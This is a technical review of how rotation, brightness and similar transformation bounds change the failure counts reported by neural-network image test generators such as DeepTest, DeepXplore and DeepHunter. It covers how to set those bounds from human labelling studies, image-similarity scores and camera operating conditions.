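Dola and colleagues' result for DLFuzz seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' inspection, which found mutants nearly identical to their seed images. A mutant that people can't tell apart from a valid seed image is still a recognisable digit and therefore valid. DLFuzz may have made larger changes in the later study, or the checker may have reacted to changes that people can't see.

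Whether it would do so depends on how it computes its score. Suppose a rebuilt digit normally differs from the original by 10 grey levels per pixel. DLFuzz's average change on MNIST is about 2.5 levels per pixel if spread evenly. If this change is unrelated to the usual errors, it raises the difference to only √(10² + 2.5²) = 10.3 levels, which would hardly ever cross a threshold.

A checker that also estimates how much each pixel normally varies could give a very different result. The background of an MNIST digit is almost always exactly black, so the checker might estimate a standard deviation of one grey level there. Under a normal distribution, a change of 2.5 levels lowers the logarithm of a pixel's probability by 2.5² / 2, or 3.125. Over 600 background pixels, the total drop is 1,875, so the checker would almost certainly reject the digit even though it looks unchanged.

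For invisible changes, Guo and colleagues' direct inspection is probably better evidence of whether an image is valid than an automated checker's rejection. Their inspection would be more convincing if people outside the team had repeated it on the images that a checker rejected.

### Rare but legitimate images

DeepXplore and DeepTest can be defended on different grounds. A learned checker judges what is normal by the training images, but these tools are meant to find conditions missing from those images. Pei and colleagues point out that the circumstances of the Google and Tesla crashes never appeared in the companies' test sets. A checker trained on similar data might have rejected a picture of a white truck against a bright sky, although the Tesla did encounter one.

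Simple changes can have the same effect. If DeepXplore brightens an MNIST digit by 40 grey levels, the black background turns dark grey. An autoencoder trained only on black backgrounds will probably reconstruct a black one, so nearly every pixel will be off by about 40 levels. The checker may then reject a digit that is still easy to read.

A high acceptance rate on ordinary photographs doesn't rule this problem out. If 1% of a car's pictures show heavy rain or a dirty lens, a checker could reject them all and still accept 99% of the car's pictures.

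This reply is strongest for moderate lighting changes, rain and dirt, which happen on real roads and usually don't change the correct answer. It is much weaker for a completely white image, or for a shear that moves the road in front of the car out of the frame. It also doesn't help when a transformation changes the label, such as by turning a 6 into a 9, because the resulting image is neither rare nor unfamiliar.

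Testers can find out whether the reply applies to a particular checker by giving it real photographs of the rare condition, such as pictures taken through a dirty lens. If the checker rejects them, its rejection of DeepXplore's dark patches isn't evidence against those mutants. If it accepts them but rejects the mutants, the patches are probably too large, too dark or otherwise unlike real dirt.

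## How much do failure counts change when the bounds change?

Of the five tools, DeepTest offers the most direct evidence. Tian and colleagues counted the failures it found in the three steering models at ten values of λ and five values of ε. λ sets how large a steering error DeepTest tolerates, and ε determines which transformation settings can contribute failures. At λ = 5, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the number of single-transformation failures from 95 to 641.

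| λ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15,666 | 18,520 | 23,391 | 24,952 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 4,066 | 5,033 | 6,778 | 7,362 | 9,259 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 3 | 1,396 | 1,741 | 2,414 | 2,627 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 4 | 501 | 642 | 965 | 1,064 | 4,884 | 4,884 | 997 | 872 |
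| 5 | 95 | 171 | 330 | 382 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 6 | 49 | 85 | 185 | 210 | 359 | 4,063 | 516 | 764 |
| 7 | 13 | 24 | 89 | 105 | 189 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 34 | 45 | 103 | 3,391 | 174 | 668 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 19 | 56 | 3,070 | 111 | 637 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The five ε columns cover single changes only, since fog, rain and guided search are exempt from the filter.

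In the λ = 5 row, failures rise from 95 to 641 as ε increases. This rise measures the effect of a bound, because a higher ε lets in failures from transformation settings that the filter had excluded. The count changes much more when λ goes from 1 to 10 at ε = 0.03, falling from 23,391 to 3. That drop isn't evidence about bounds, because raising λ only makes the test oracle more lenient and doesn't change the images.

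The paper measures how the bounds affect failure counts only indirectly, because ε selects settings by the model's mean error, not by their strength. The settings added at ε = 0.05 are probably stronger rotations, shifts and other transformations. The paper's six printed examples of failures from single transformations all come from the weaker half of their ranges, such as a rotation of 6 degrees and a brightness bias of 50. This is consistent with the filter mostly removing strong settings, though six hand-picked images are weak evidence.

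The entry of 4,884 at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05 must be a mistake. Every failure at λ = 4 is also a failure at λ = 3, so the count can't exceed 3,376. It can't be below 1,064 either, because a higher ε only adds settings. The fog count in the same row is also 4,884, so someone probably copied it into the wrong column. Interpolating between the counts at λ = 3 and λ = 5 gives roughly 1,500.

### Why the effect of ε varies

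The failure count rises in uneven jumps because raising ε admits a whole setting at once. At λ = 5, raising ε from 0.03 to 0.04 adds 52 failures, and raising it from 0.04 to 0.05 adds 259. There is no sign in these numbers that the count would level off soon after 0.05.

The effect of ε also depends heavily on λ. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the failure count by 1.9 at λ = 1, by 6.7 at λ = 5 and by 34 at λ = 8. This is probably because a failure at λ = 8 requires a very large steering error, and a setting that causes many such errors also has a high mean error. A low ε therefore removes most of the settings where these failures occur.

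At λ = 1, DeepTest reports a failure for every image whose squared error exceeds the model's average squared error, so even a transformation that changes nothing would produce failures. If the steering errors followed a normal distribution around zero, 32% of unchanged images would fail at λ = 1, 2.5% at λ = 5 and 0.2% at λ = 10. Some of the 23,391 failures at λ = 1 were therefore probably not caused by the transformations.

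Different thresholds can also give similar counts for different sets of failures. DeepTest reports 330 failures at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, and 359 at λ = 6 and ε = 0.05. The second pair of values allows more settings but requires larger errors, which a reader couldn't tell from the totals alone.

λ even determines which kind of change looks most dangerous. At ε = 0.03, single changes account for 59% of all reported failures at λ = 1, 5% at λ = 5 and less than 0.1% at λ = 10. Fog accounts for 81% at λ = 10.

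### How many of the extra failures are real?

The developers reviewed DeepTest's failures at only one point in the table, λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, and judged 27 of the 330 failures from single changes to be false. Their count still limits how many failures could be real at other values of ε, because any setting that passes at a low ε also passes at a higher one.

| ε (at λ = 5) | Reported failures | False failures | Real failures |
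| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 95 | 0 to 27 | 68 to 95 |
| 0.03 | 330 | 27 | 303 |
| 0.05 | 641 | 27 to 338 | 303 to 614 |

With ε at 0.01, DeepTest therefore misses at least 208 of the real failures that it finds at 0.03. This is good evidence that a tight bound can make a generator miss many real failures, at least if the reviewers judged the images correctly.

It's unclear whether extending the bound to 0.05 gains anything. The 311 additional reports could all be real or all be false, so the share of false failures could be anywhere from 4% to 53%. Reviewing those 311 images would settle the question and take little work compared with the 6,339 the developers reviewed.

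### The counts from DeepXplore and DeepHunter

Pei and colleagues used only lighting changes on 2,000 ImageNet seed images per run and found 1,969 disagreements for VGG-16, 1,976 for VGG-19 and 1,996 for ResNet50. Each seed image can produce at most one disagreement, so these counts are close to the maximum. The models therefore disagree on nearly every photograph at some brightness, but the counts can't be used to tell whether the photograph is then slightly dimmed or almost white.

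DeepXplore ran with only one set of bounds, so its results aren't a controlled comparison of different bounds. On MNIST, the same lighting rule gave between 827 and 1,968 disagreements, but the models and images also differed.

A cap on the total change could lower the ImageNet counts a lot or hardly at all. A single run would give the count for every possible cap if DeepXplore recorded how far each image had moved from its seed when the models first disagreed. For example, the count under a cap of 40 grey levels would be the number of seed images on which the models disagreed before the change exceeded 40 levels.

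One of DeepXplore's experiments shows that larger changes don't always come with more failures. When the search also rewarded neuron coverage, the mutants moved further from their seed images, but disagreements fell in all three trials: from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658. The reward changes the direction of the search, so this isn't a test of a bound either. The trials do give a rough idea of how much counts vary by chance. If they differed only in their randomly picked seed images, the counts without the reward varied by 19%, from 734 to 871, under the same settings.

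DeepHunter's failure counts vary far more than this when the bounds stay the same. Xie and colleagues ran each search for 24 hours and changed only the coverage measure used to decide which mutants to keep.

| Model | Failures with neuron coverage | Range for the five other coverage measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-1 | 6,900 | 1,100 to 8,600 |
| LeNet-4 | 4,700 | 600 to 4,500 |
| LeNet-5 | 2,900 | 700 to 3,300 |
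| ResNet-20 | 0 | 6,100 to 7,900 |
| VGG-16 | 2,200 | 6,300 to 8,500 |
| MobileNet | 1,500 | 9,600 to 16,600 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,300 | 8,100 to 9,700 |

The developers attribute ResNet-20's count of zero failures under neuron coverage to the use of single, conservatively bounded changes. This explanation is plausible, but the table can't confirm it because every search used the same bounds. With those bounds, the count rises above zero when the coverage measure changes. Testing the explanation would require running ResNet-20 again with neuron coverage and looser bounds.

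### From an error curve to a failure count

A controlled test keeps the model, the seed images and the search method fixed and varies only the size of the change. The result is a curve *e*(*q*), the share of mutants that fail at each value *q* of the transformation parameter. Suppose a tool makes *N* mutants and picks each rotation at random between 0 and a bound *B*. The expected number of reports is then

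$$\text{reports}(B) = \frac{N}{B}\int_0^B e(q)\,dq$$

In other words, the count is *N* times the average height of the curve up to the bound. Take an invented model that fails on 1% of mutants rotated by up to 10 degrees, 3% between 10 and 20 degrees, 10% between 20 and 30, and 30% between 30 and 40. With 1,000 mutants in each run, the bound has this effect:

| Largest rotation | Expected reports |
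| --- | --- |
| 10 degrees | 10 |
| 20 degrees | 20 |
| 30 degrees | 47 |
| 40 degrees | 110 |

The number of reported failures rises elevenfold as the bound widens, although the model stays the same. The count rises faster at wider bounds, so the last 10 degrees add more reported failures than the first 30.

A wider range also leaves fewer tests for mild rotations. With a bound of 10 degrees, all 1,000 mutants are rotated by at most 10 degrees, and they produce 10 reports. With a bound of 40 degrees, only about 250 mutants are rotated that little, and they produce two or three reports. A developer who cares mostly about slightly tilted cameras would therefore learn less from the 40-degree run, even though it produces 110 reports in total.

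### Measured effects of rotation and translation

The clearest older measurement comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction, using 31 rotations and 5 shifts along each axis. They counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all 775 combinations. CIFAR-10 in the table is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

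| Images | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy under the worst combination | Correctly classified images that can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99% | 26% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% | 97% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% | 59% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On ImageNet, for example, a loss of 45 of the 76 percentage points is 59%. A test generator that started from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and searched this range completely would therefore find a failure for about 590 of them. At a bound of zero it would find none, which gives a second point on the curve of failures against bounds for each dataset.

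Like the tool developers, Engstrom's team chose these limits to keep the images visually similar to natural ones, rather than by measuring when labels change. Rotating a digit by 30 degrees will rarely turn it into another digit, so most of the failures on MNIST are probably real. On photographs, a shift of 24 pixels out of 299 can push a small object near the edge partly out of the frame, but that can't explain a loss of 45 points.

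Two runs with identical bounds can produce very different failure counts if one tries more mutants per seed image. Engstrom and colleagues found that a random rotation and shift did far less damage than the worst of the 775 combinations, and that following the gradient was also much weaker than trying them all. If a seed image fails at 5% of the positions within the bound, one random attempt has a 5% chance of finding a failure, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance, and an exhaustive search always finds one.

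These results also make DeepHunter's count of zero surprising. Its ResNet-20 classifies CIFAR-10 images with 91.7% accuracy, close to the 93% of the network whose accuracy fell to 3%. If DeepHunter's ranges had been close to 30 degrees and 10%, single changes should have caused many errors in 24 hours. Either the ranges were much tighter, or something other than the bounds kept the count at zero.

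### Rotation in newer vision models

Newer models could have very different curves. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) studied rotation in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They first tested the models' vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, by comparing the list for an upright character with the list for a rotated copy. The lists stayed very similar up to about 30 degrees and became less similar at larger angles.

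The similarity fell most for DINOv2, especially on printed letters, and less for SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For some handwritten scripts, the similarity rose again at certain angles, probably because some characters look a bit like themselves after a quarter turn. In those cases, a tool that picks angles at random could report fewer failures after the tester widens the range.

The team then showed complete models two images and asked whether rotating one would give the other. On printed English letters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 79% of the rotated copies, GPT-5.2 53%, Qwen3-VL-30B 32%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B 2%. All four rarely mistook two different letters for the same one, so nearly all the errors were failures to recognise a rotated copy.

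This task measures how well models recognize matching pairs, so its error rates are not misclassification rates. The models were more accurate when the question was whether two images contained the same object. The task has one advantage for a test generator: the correct answer doesn't depend on the angle, so the generator needs no bound to preserve the label. A 6 turned upside down is still a rotated copy of that 6, even if it now looks like a 9.

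The averages over all angles also hide the information that a tester would need to set a bound. They fit nine angles in steps of 10 degrees, since 52 letters at nine angles make 468 pairs and GPT-5.2's score of 53.42% is exactly 250 of them. Those 250 could be distributed in very different ways:

- GPT-5.2 might recognise every letter up to 40 degrees, 42 of the 52 letters at 50 degrees, and none beyond that. A test with a bound of 30 degrees would then find no failures.
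- It might recognise about 28 letters at every angle. The same test would then find about 73 failures among 156 pairs.

Failure counts also depend on the kind of image. Among copies rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of photographs and 85% of sketches of the same kinds of object. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 85% and 73%, respectively. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising familiar objects than on geometry. A curve measured on photographs may therefore badly underestimate failures on digits or road signs, even for the same model and range of angles.

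### Splitting a count into real and false failures

None of these curves separates real failures from false ones, so a rising count can mean that the tool has found more faults, that the transformations have changed the correct label of more images, or both. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 rotated digits through a classifier, then widens the range of rotation and runs another 1,000, and the number of reported failures rises from 20 to 200. The tester can't tell from these counts how many of the extra 180 are real.

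| Outcome | Narrow range | Wide range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported failures | 20 | 200 |
| Label changed, and the model gave the new correct answer | 1 | 90 |
| Label unchanged, and the model was wrong | 19 | 110 |
| Share of reports that are false | 5% | 45% |

Reported failures increased by a factor of 10, but real failures increased by a factor of only 5.8. Of the 180 additional reports, 91 are real and 89 are false, so a reviewer would discard about half of them.

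The better range depends on how the tester uses the reports. If someone reviews all 200, the wide range is clearly better, because reviewing 180 more pictures yields 91 more real failures. If the developers retrain the model on the reported images with their old labels, the narrow range is safer, because 90 of the wide range's 200 labels would be wrong.

Subtracting the false failures still doesn't give the total number of wrong answers. Suppose the wide range turned another 10 digits into different ones and the model kept giving the old answer. The tool would count these answers as correct, so it would report only 110 of the model's 120 mistakes.

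The simple subtraction is also wrong when a 6 has become a 9 and the model outputs "4", because the label has changed but the failure is real. Reviewers should therefore record each mutant's correct label, not just whether it changed.

### Comparing the counts of two tools

DeepXplore and DeepHunter both tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. DeepXplore found 1,996 failures. DeepHunter found 1,300 with neuron coverage and up to 9,700 with the other coverage measures. The highest count is about five times DeepXplore's, but this is not enough to show that DeepHunter is better at finding faults.

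DeepXplore counted at most one disagreement for each of its 2,000 seed images, while DeepHunter started from 500 and could report many mutants of the same seed. DeepHunter's 9,700 failures average about 19 per seed image, but they might come from all 500 seeds or from a small fraction of them. The two tools also use different bounds, kinds of change and test oracles, so their counts would be hard to compare even with all false failures removed.

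Pei and colleagues warn against judging image tests by the number of failures alone, because tiny changes to one failing image can produce many more failures with the same cause. A tight cap doesn't prevent this, and may even encourage it if a tool makes hundreds of nearly identical mutants of one misclassified photograph.

If both tools save their mutants, a tester can make the comparison fairer after the runs by discarding every mutant that breaks either tool's bounds and counting the seed images that still have at least one failure. This works well for a pixel cap or a brightness range. It's harder when the tools use different kinds of change, since there may be hardly any mutants that both could have made. In that case, it makes more sense to compare the tools separately for each kind of change than to look for a single winner.

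### What to publish with a count

A reader needs several other numbers to interpret a failure count:

- The complete bounds, including both ends of every parameter range, the image size, the scale of the pixel values, any cap on the total change, and the image from which the tool measures it.
- The rule for reporting a failure, with any tolerance, and the number of failures that this rule gives on the unchanged seed images.
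- The number of seed images, the number of mutants tried, and the number of seed images with at least one failure.
- The number of mutants and failures in each part of the range, such as every 5 degrees of rotation. Readers with a stricter view of what is realistic can then work out the count for a tighter bound themselves.
- The number of reports that people checked, how many of them were false, and how the checkers chose them.
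- The count for at least one tighter and one looser bound, with everything else unchanged.

The breakdown by parameter value is probably the most useful of these, and it takes almost no extra work because the tool already has the value it used for each mutant. If a mutant was made by a chain of changes instead of a single one, the tool would have to record the total rotation, shift or change in brightness.

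DeepTest comes closest to reporting everything on this list. It gives parameter ranges, a table of thresholds and a review of the reported failures, but not the settings that passed at each ε or the number of failures for each setting. Without those, a reader can't tell whether the 311 extra reports at ε = 0.05 came from rotations of 9 degrees or 30 degrees.

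## How can the bounds be set from measurements?

The most direct method is to show people images changed by increasing amounts and record how often they still give the seed image's label. Testers then set the bound where accuracy starts to fall. They can also base bounds on a measure of image similarity or on the conditions in which the camera will be used. Both alternatives need less human work but give weaker evidence that the labels stay correct.

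An even easier option is to copy an earlier tool's limits, as Li, Wong and colleagues did in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They reuse DeepHunter's pixel rule and mainly use pixel-value transformations, because affine ones may make an image unrecognisable. They therefore don't have to decide how far to rotate an image, but their tool can't test whether a tilted camera causes the model to make errors.

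### A scale for visual change

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the rule that a change which doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the model's. It sets the bound on the visible effect of a change instead of on the transformation parameter, because the same parameter value can affect two images very differently. The same increase in brightness may make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but wash it out in a bright one.

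They call this effect the visual change, Δv, and calculate it with two existing measures of image quality. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the changed image. A second measure, VSNR, detects changes that nobody can see. For a seed image *x* and a mutant *x′*,

$$
\Delta_v(x,x') =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\
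1-\text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

A mutant with a VIF of 0.6 therefore has a visual change of 0.4, and one that has lost all of the original image's visual information has a visual change of 1. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a brightened photograph of a car has a visual change of 0.507 and a blurred one 0.985, although they say people can easily recognise the car in both.

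VIF only suits changes that weaken the image signal or add noise to it, such as changes in brightness, contrast and blur. It doesn't suit rotation, shifts, scaling or shearing, so it can't be used to set bounds for affine transformations. VIF also relies on the statistics of natural scenes, which a white digit on a black background may not fit well.

### From people's answers to a limit

For each of eight kinds of change, Hu and colleagues followed roughly this procedure:

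1. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, about half of them showing cars, and changed each one by a random amount.
2. They showed every changed photograph to five people for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and asked whether it showed a car. They collected the same number of answers for the unchanged photographs, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
3. They sorted the changed photographs into intervals of Δv, calculated the share of correct answers in each interval and smoothed the resulting curve.
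4. They used a one-sided statistical test to find the interval where accuracy had dropped below accuracy on the unchanged photographs. The tolerated range ends there.

A tester can then calculate Δv for every mutant and discard those above the limit. If the tool always measures Δv from the seed image, the limit also applies to the combined effect of successive small pixel changes.

This procedure tests label preservation directly, which a learned validity checker can't do. If a transformation turned a 4 into a 9, people would answer "9" and their accuracy against the original label would fall.

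About 2,000 people gave 80,000 answers in the ImageNet experiment. The changed photographs were on screen for only 1,000 seconds per kind of change. Hu and colleagues compare this with the 600,000 seconds needed to label a training set of 100,000 images three times.

The main statistical weakness is in the fourth step, because a small experiment can easily miss a real drop in accuracy. If people are right on 95% of unchanged photographs, their accuracy must fall to about 92% before the drop is significant with 250 answers in an interval, and to 84% with 25 answers. A tester who collects fewer answers will therefore tend to get a looser bound, even though less evidence should lead to a tighter one.

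The published formula also needs checking before reuse. Hu and colleagues describe the limit as the point of a significant drop, where an ordinary p-value would be below 0.05, but the formula selects the first interval where the test's probability is at least 0.05.

### What people tolerated

Hu and colleagues calculated two limits for each kind of change. One marks where people's accuracy drops, and the other marks where their answers stop matching those for the unchanged photograph. They repeated the experiment with four kinds of change on CIFAR-10's much smaller images.

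| Change | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: same answer | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
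| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(The paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness on ImageNet, which doesn't match its table.)

The accuracy limits on ImageNet range from 0.48 to 0.98, so a single cap on Δv would be too loose for colour jitter or far too tight for blur. The limits also depend on the images. People tolerated JPEG compression up to 0.94 on ImageNet but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10, probably because a 32 × 32 photograph already has little detail.

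The 0.28 for contrast can differ so much from the 0.77 because accuracy stays level when as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. But different people judged the changed and unchanged versions, so some of the changed answers are disagreements between people. The accuracy limit is probably the better guide for label preservation.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the limits depend on which photographs people saw. They recalculated the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and the confidence intervals overlapped those for the full set. The overlap is encouraging, but the subsets were part of the full set, so some agreement was guaranteed.

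None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. ResNet-50 classified 99.53% of unchanged photographs correctly as car or not car, and 99.08% of those with tolerable Gaussian noise. The estimated drop was 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, and the pass rule requires the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations to be zero or less. With that standard deviation, even a model that did equally well on both sets would fail.

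### How the question affects the limit

People can correctly answer "Is there a car?" even when an image has lost a great deal of information. Someone who sees only a grey blur may answer "not a car" and be right for half of the photographs. A blur limit of 0.98 therefore doesn't mean that people could still tell a taxi from a police car. A tester whose model distinguishes 1,000 classes would need tighter bounds.

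The follow-up study by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, is consistent with this. They tested 14 kinds of image change with 7,718 people, who chose among 16 categories. Accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point, then quickly. For noise, the rapid fall began at a Δv of about 0.8, compared with the limit of 0.91 for Gaussian noise in the car experiment. The two studies used different analyses, so the number of categories may not explain the whole gap.

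The short viewing time, by contrast, probably makes the range narrower. Many people who miss an object in 200 milliseconds would recognise it in five seconds, and the label is correct either way. Hu and colleagues chose the short time to make the comparison with a neural network fair. A tester who only wants to know whether the label is still correct could let people look for as long as they like.

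Some models can also recognize images that people can't. Shen and colleagues found that three models were more accurate than people on images with Gaussian noise above a Δv of 0.85. A limit based on human performance would exclude these images even though they contain enough information for a correct answer.

Shen and colleagues found that people respond almost identically to some kinds of image change, which is their most useful result for a tester with a small budget. Four types of noise gave similar accuracy curves, and so did five types of blur, so a tester can set the limit for a whole group with one experiment. To find such groups quickly, they suggest showing people pairs of images and asking whether both have the same kind of change. If people do no better than guessing, the two kinds can probably share a limit. This check took about 5 minutes, compared with 5.55 hours for the full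 experiment.

They also found that equal steps in a parameter don't give equal steps in visible effect. The strength of shot noise, for example, grows exponentially with its parameter, and uniformly chosen values covered only 59% of the Δv scale. DeepTest used ten equally spaced settings, so their visible effects may be similarly uneven.

### Filtering mutants by image similarity

A computed similarity score can be used on each new kind of change without recruiting participants. In *DeepEvolution*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) combine such a score with manual tuning. They first adjust the range of each transformation parameter by hand until the images at both ends seem to keep their meaning. For each mutant, the tool applies all the pixel-value transformations in sequence, then makes four more mutants from the result by translating, scaling, shearing or rotating it. It rejects any mutant whose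 structural similarity (SSIM) to the seed image is below a threshold, which Ben Braiek and Khomh also tuned but don't state.

Wang et al. (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced SSIM to measure how much an image has deteriorated. It compares small patches at the same position in two images and averages the scores. For two patches *x* and *y*, the score is

$$
\text{SSIM} =
\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot
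\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot
\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}
$$

Here μ is the average grey level of a patch, σ is the standard deviation of its grey levels, and σ_xy measures whether the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The small constants prevent division by zero. The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. Two identical patches score 1.

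A uniform brightening affects only the first factor, as long as no pixel reaches 255. A rotation or shift mostly affects the third, because it moves the light and dark areas to other pixels. The table gives a single patch's score after each of several changes, computed with the usual constants.

| Patch | Change | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph with an average grey level of 128 | Brighter by 20 levels | 0.99 |
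| The same photograph | Brighter by 100 levels | 0.85 |
| 8 × 8 pixels of black with a white upright stroke 2 pixels wide | Stroke moved sideways by 1 pixel | 0.33 |
| The same stroke | Stroke moved sideways by 2 pixels | −0.33 |
| Entirely black | Brighter by 20 levels | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.7 would accept a patch brightened by 100 levels but reject one whose stroke had moved by one pixel. Rotating a digit by 6 degrees moves the ends of a 20-pixel stroke by about one pixel. If the tester lowers the threshold enough to allow moderate rotations, the threshold hardly restricts brightness changes in photographs.

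The last row shows a problem with MNIST in particular, because most of a digit image is black and a barely visible brightening reduces the score of a black patch almost to zero. If half of the patches are black, brightening the whole image by 20 levels lowers its average score to 0.51 or less. DeepEvolution's two datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10, so one threshold for both would treat the same brightening very differently.

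Other work partly supports this reading. *How to Evaluate Semantic Communications for Images with ViTScore Metric?* (2023) describes SSIM as good at comparing luminance and contrast but unsuitable for rotation and translation. But *CSIM* (2024) cites medical imaging research in which misaligned images still scored high. Both can be true because SSIM averages over the whole image, and if an image is mostly smooth or empty, a small shift leaves most patches unchanged.

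Switching to a similarity measure that is less sensitive to movement doesn't solve the problem. *CSIM* mentions a variant of SSIM designed to be insensitive to translation, scaling and rotation, and *PointSSIM* (2025) introduces a measure that is unaffected by rotation. But a measure that is completely unaffected by rotation can't be used to set a bound on it. It would give a perfect score to a 6 turned upside down, even though the image now looks like a 9.

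Limiting the two kinds of change separately makes more sense. DeepEvolution applies its affine transformation last, so it could calculate SSIM just before that step and rely on the parameter range to limit the rotation. The tester would still need a separate SSIM threshold for each dataset, and ideally for each pixel-value transformation. People would have to label some images near each threshold, because SSIM doesn't indicate at what score a digit becomes unreadable. Wang et al. compared quality measures with people's ratings of 344 compressed images, which is different from asking people what the images show.

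Ben Braiek and Khomh checked a random sample of their mutants by hand, with a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error, and found them all correct. The usual formula for these values gives a sample of about 380. If all 380 kept their labels, up to 0.8% of all mutants could still have changed labels. Those mutants could make up a larger share of the errors that a search reports. One search found 3,601 errors from 100 MNIST digits. If it made about 50,000 mutants, as its settings suggest, 0.8% would be 400 mutants, which could be 11% of the errors.

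### Ranges from operating conditions

A camera's surroundings and mounting limit what it can record, so a tester can also measure how much tilt, shift or exposure error occurs in practice. Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of computer vision hazards, to decide which changes were relevant to safety. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries and matched 45 of 50 available transformations to them. The checklist is a reasonable way to choose the kinds of change, but the tester still has to find out how strong each one gets.

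The bound on a shift can be set from the camera's mounting tolerance. Suppose a bracket can hold a camera up to 2 degrees off to one side, and the camera takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree horizontal field of view. The focal length is then 320 / tan 30° = 554 pixels, so a 2-degree error moves distant objects by 554 × tan 2° = 19 pixels. A sideways shift of 100 pixels, the largest in DeepTest, would require an error of about 10 degrees. Under these assumptions, only the smallest of DeepTest's ten shifts is within the mounting tolerance.

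Exposure needs a similar conversion. Cameras usually store brightness on a compressed scale, commonly approximated by raising the amount of light to the power 1/2.2. Multiplying the stored pixel values by 3, as DeepTest's strongest contrast setting does, then corresponds to 3^2.2, or about 11, times as much light, which is 3.5 stops of overexposure. A tester can compare this with the exposure errors in real recordings, although the exact figure depends on the camera's processing.

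Recordings can also provide the range directly. If a vehicle logs its camera's tilt, the tester can use the largest angle on record as the bound. To be 95% confident that this angle covers at least 99.9% of what the camera encounters, the tester needs *n* independent measurements such that

$$0.999^n \le 0.05$$

This gives *n* = 2,995. A camera records that many frames in a couple of minutes, but neighbouring frames have almost the same tilt, so the measurements should come from many different roads and drives. Even a large collection may not represent the places where the cars will be driven. For example, Hu and colleagues note that heavy snow matters less for cars in tropical regions.

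A mutant within the operating range is probably a realistic input, but it may not keep its label. A careful tester would therefore measure both the operating range and the range in which people can still label the image correctly, and use the narrower one for automatic tests.

If the operating range extends beyond the human limit, the conditions outside that limit are still worth testing, but they need a different test oracle. In fog too thick for anyone to determine the steering angle, for example, the test could check whether the car slows down or hands over control.

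### Adaptive scaling

The word "adaptive" suggests a tool that finds its own bounds, but Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt only the size of the search steps. Their fuzzer takes the bounds as an input. A file or the user gives each pixel an interval from *l* to *u*, and the fuzzer sets that pixel's step to

$$\text{step} = s\,(u-l)$$

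where *s* is between 0 and 1. Suppose one pixel may vary over a range of 0.2 and another over 0.02. With *s* = 0.1, their steps are 0.02 and 0.002, so both pixels can cross their ranges in ten steps. A simpler version gives every pixel the same step, based on the average range. That would be 0.011 here, more than half of the second pixel's range. The value of *s* grows each time the fuzzer returns to a seed, so later attempts move further.

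If a step takes a pixel's value outside its interval, the fuzzer sets the value to the nearest end of the interval. The intervals stay fixed around the original image, so the total change remains within bounds no matter how many steps are in the chain.

Zhang and Sui judged the settings of *s* by how many wrong predictions they produced. On small ImageNet photographs, the version with separate steps found 20,442 at *s* = 0.01, 23,905 at 0.05 and 19,838 at 0.5. They counted every prediction that differed from the original label as wrong, and don't report asking people whether the labels were still correct. They therefore tuned the method to find wrong predictions, not to keep the labels correct.

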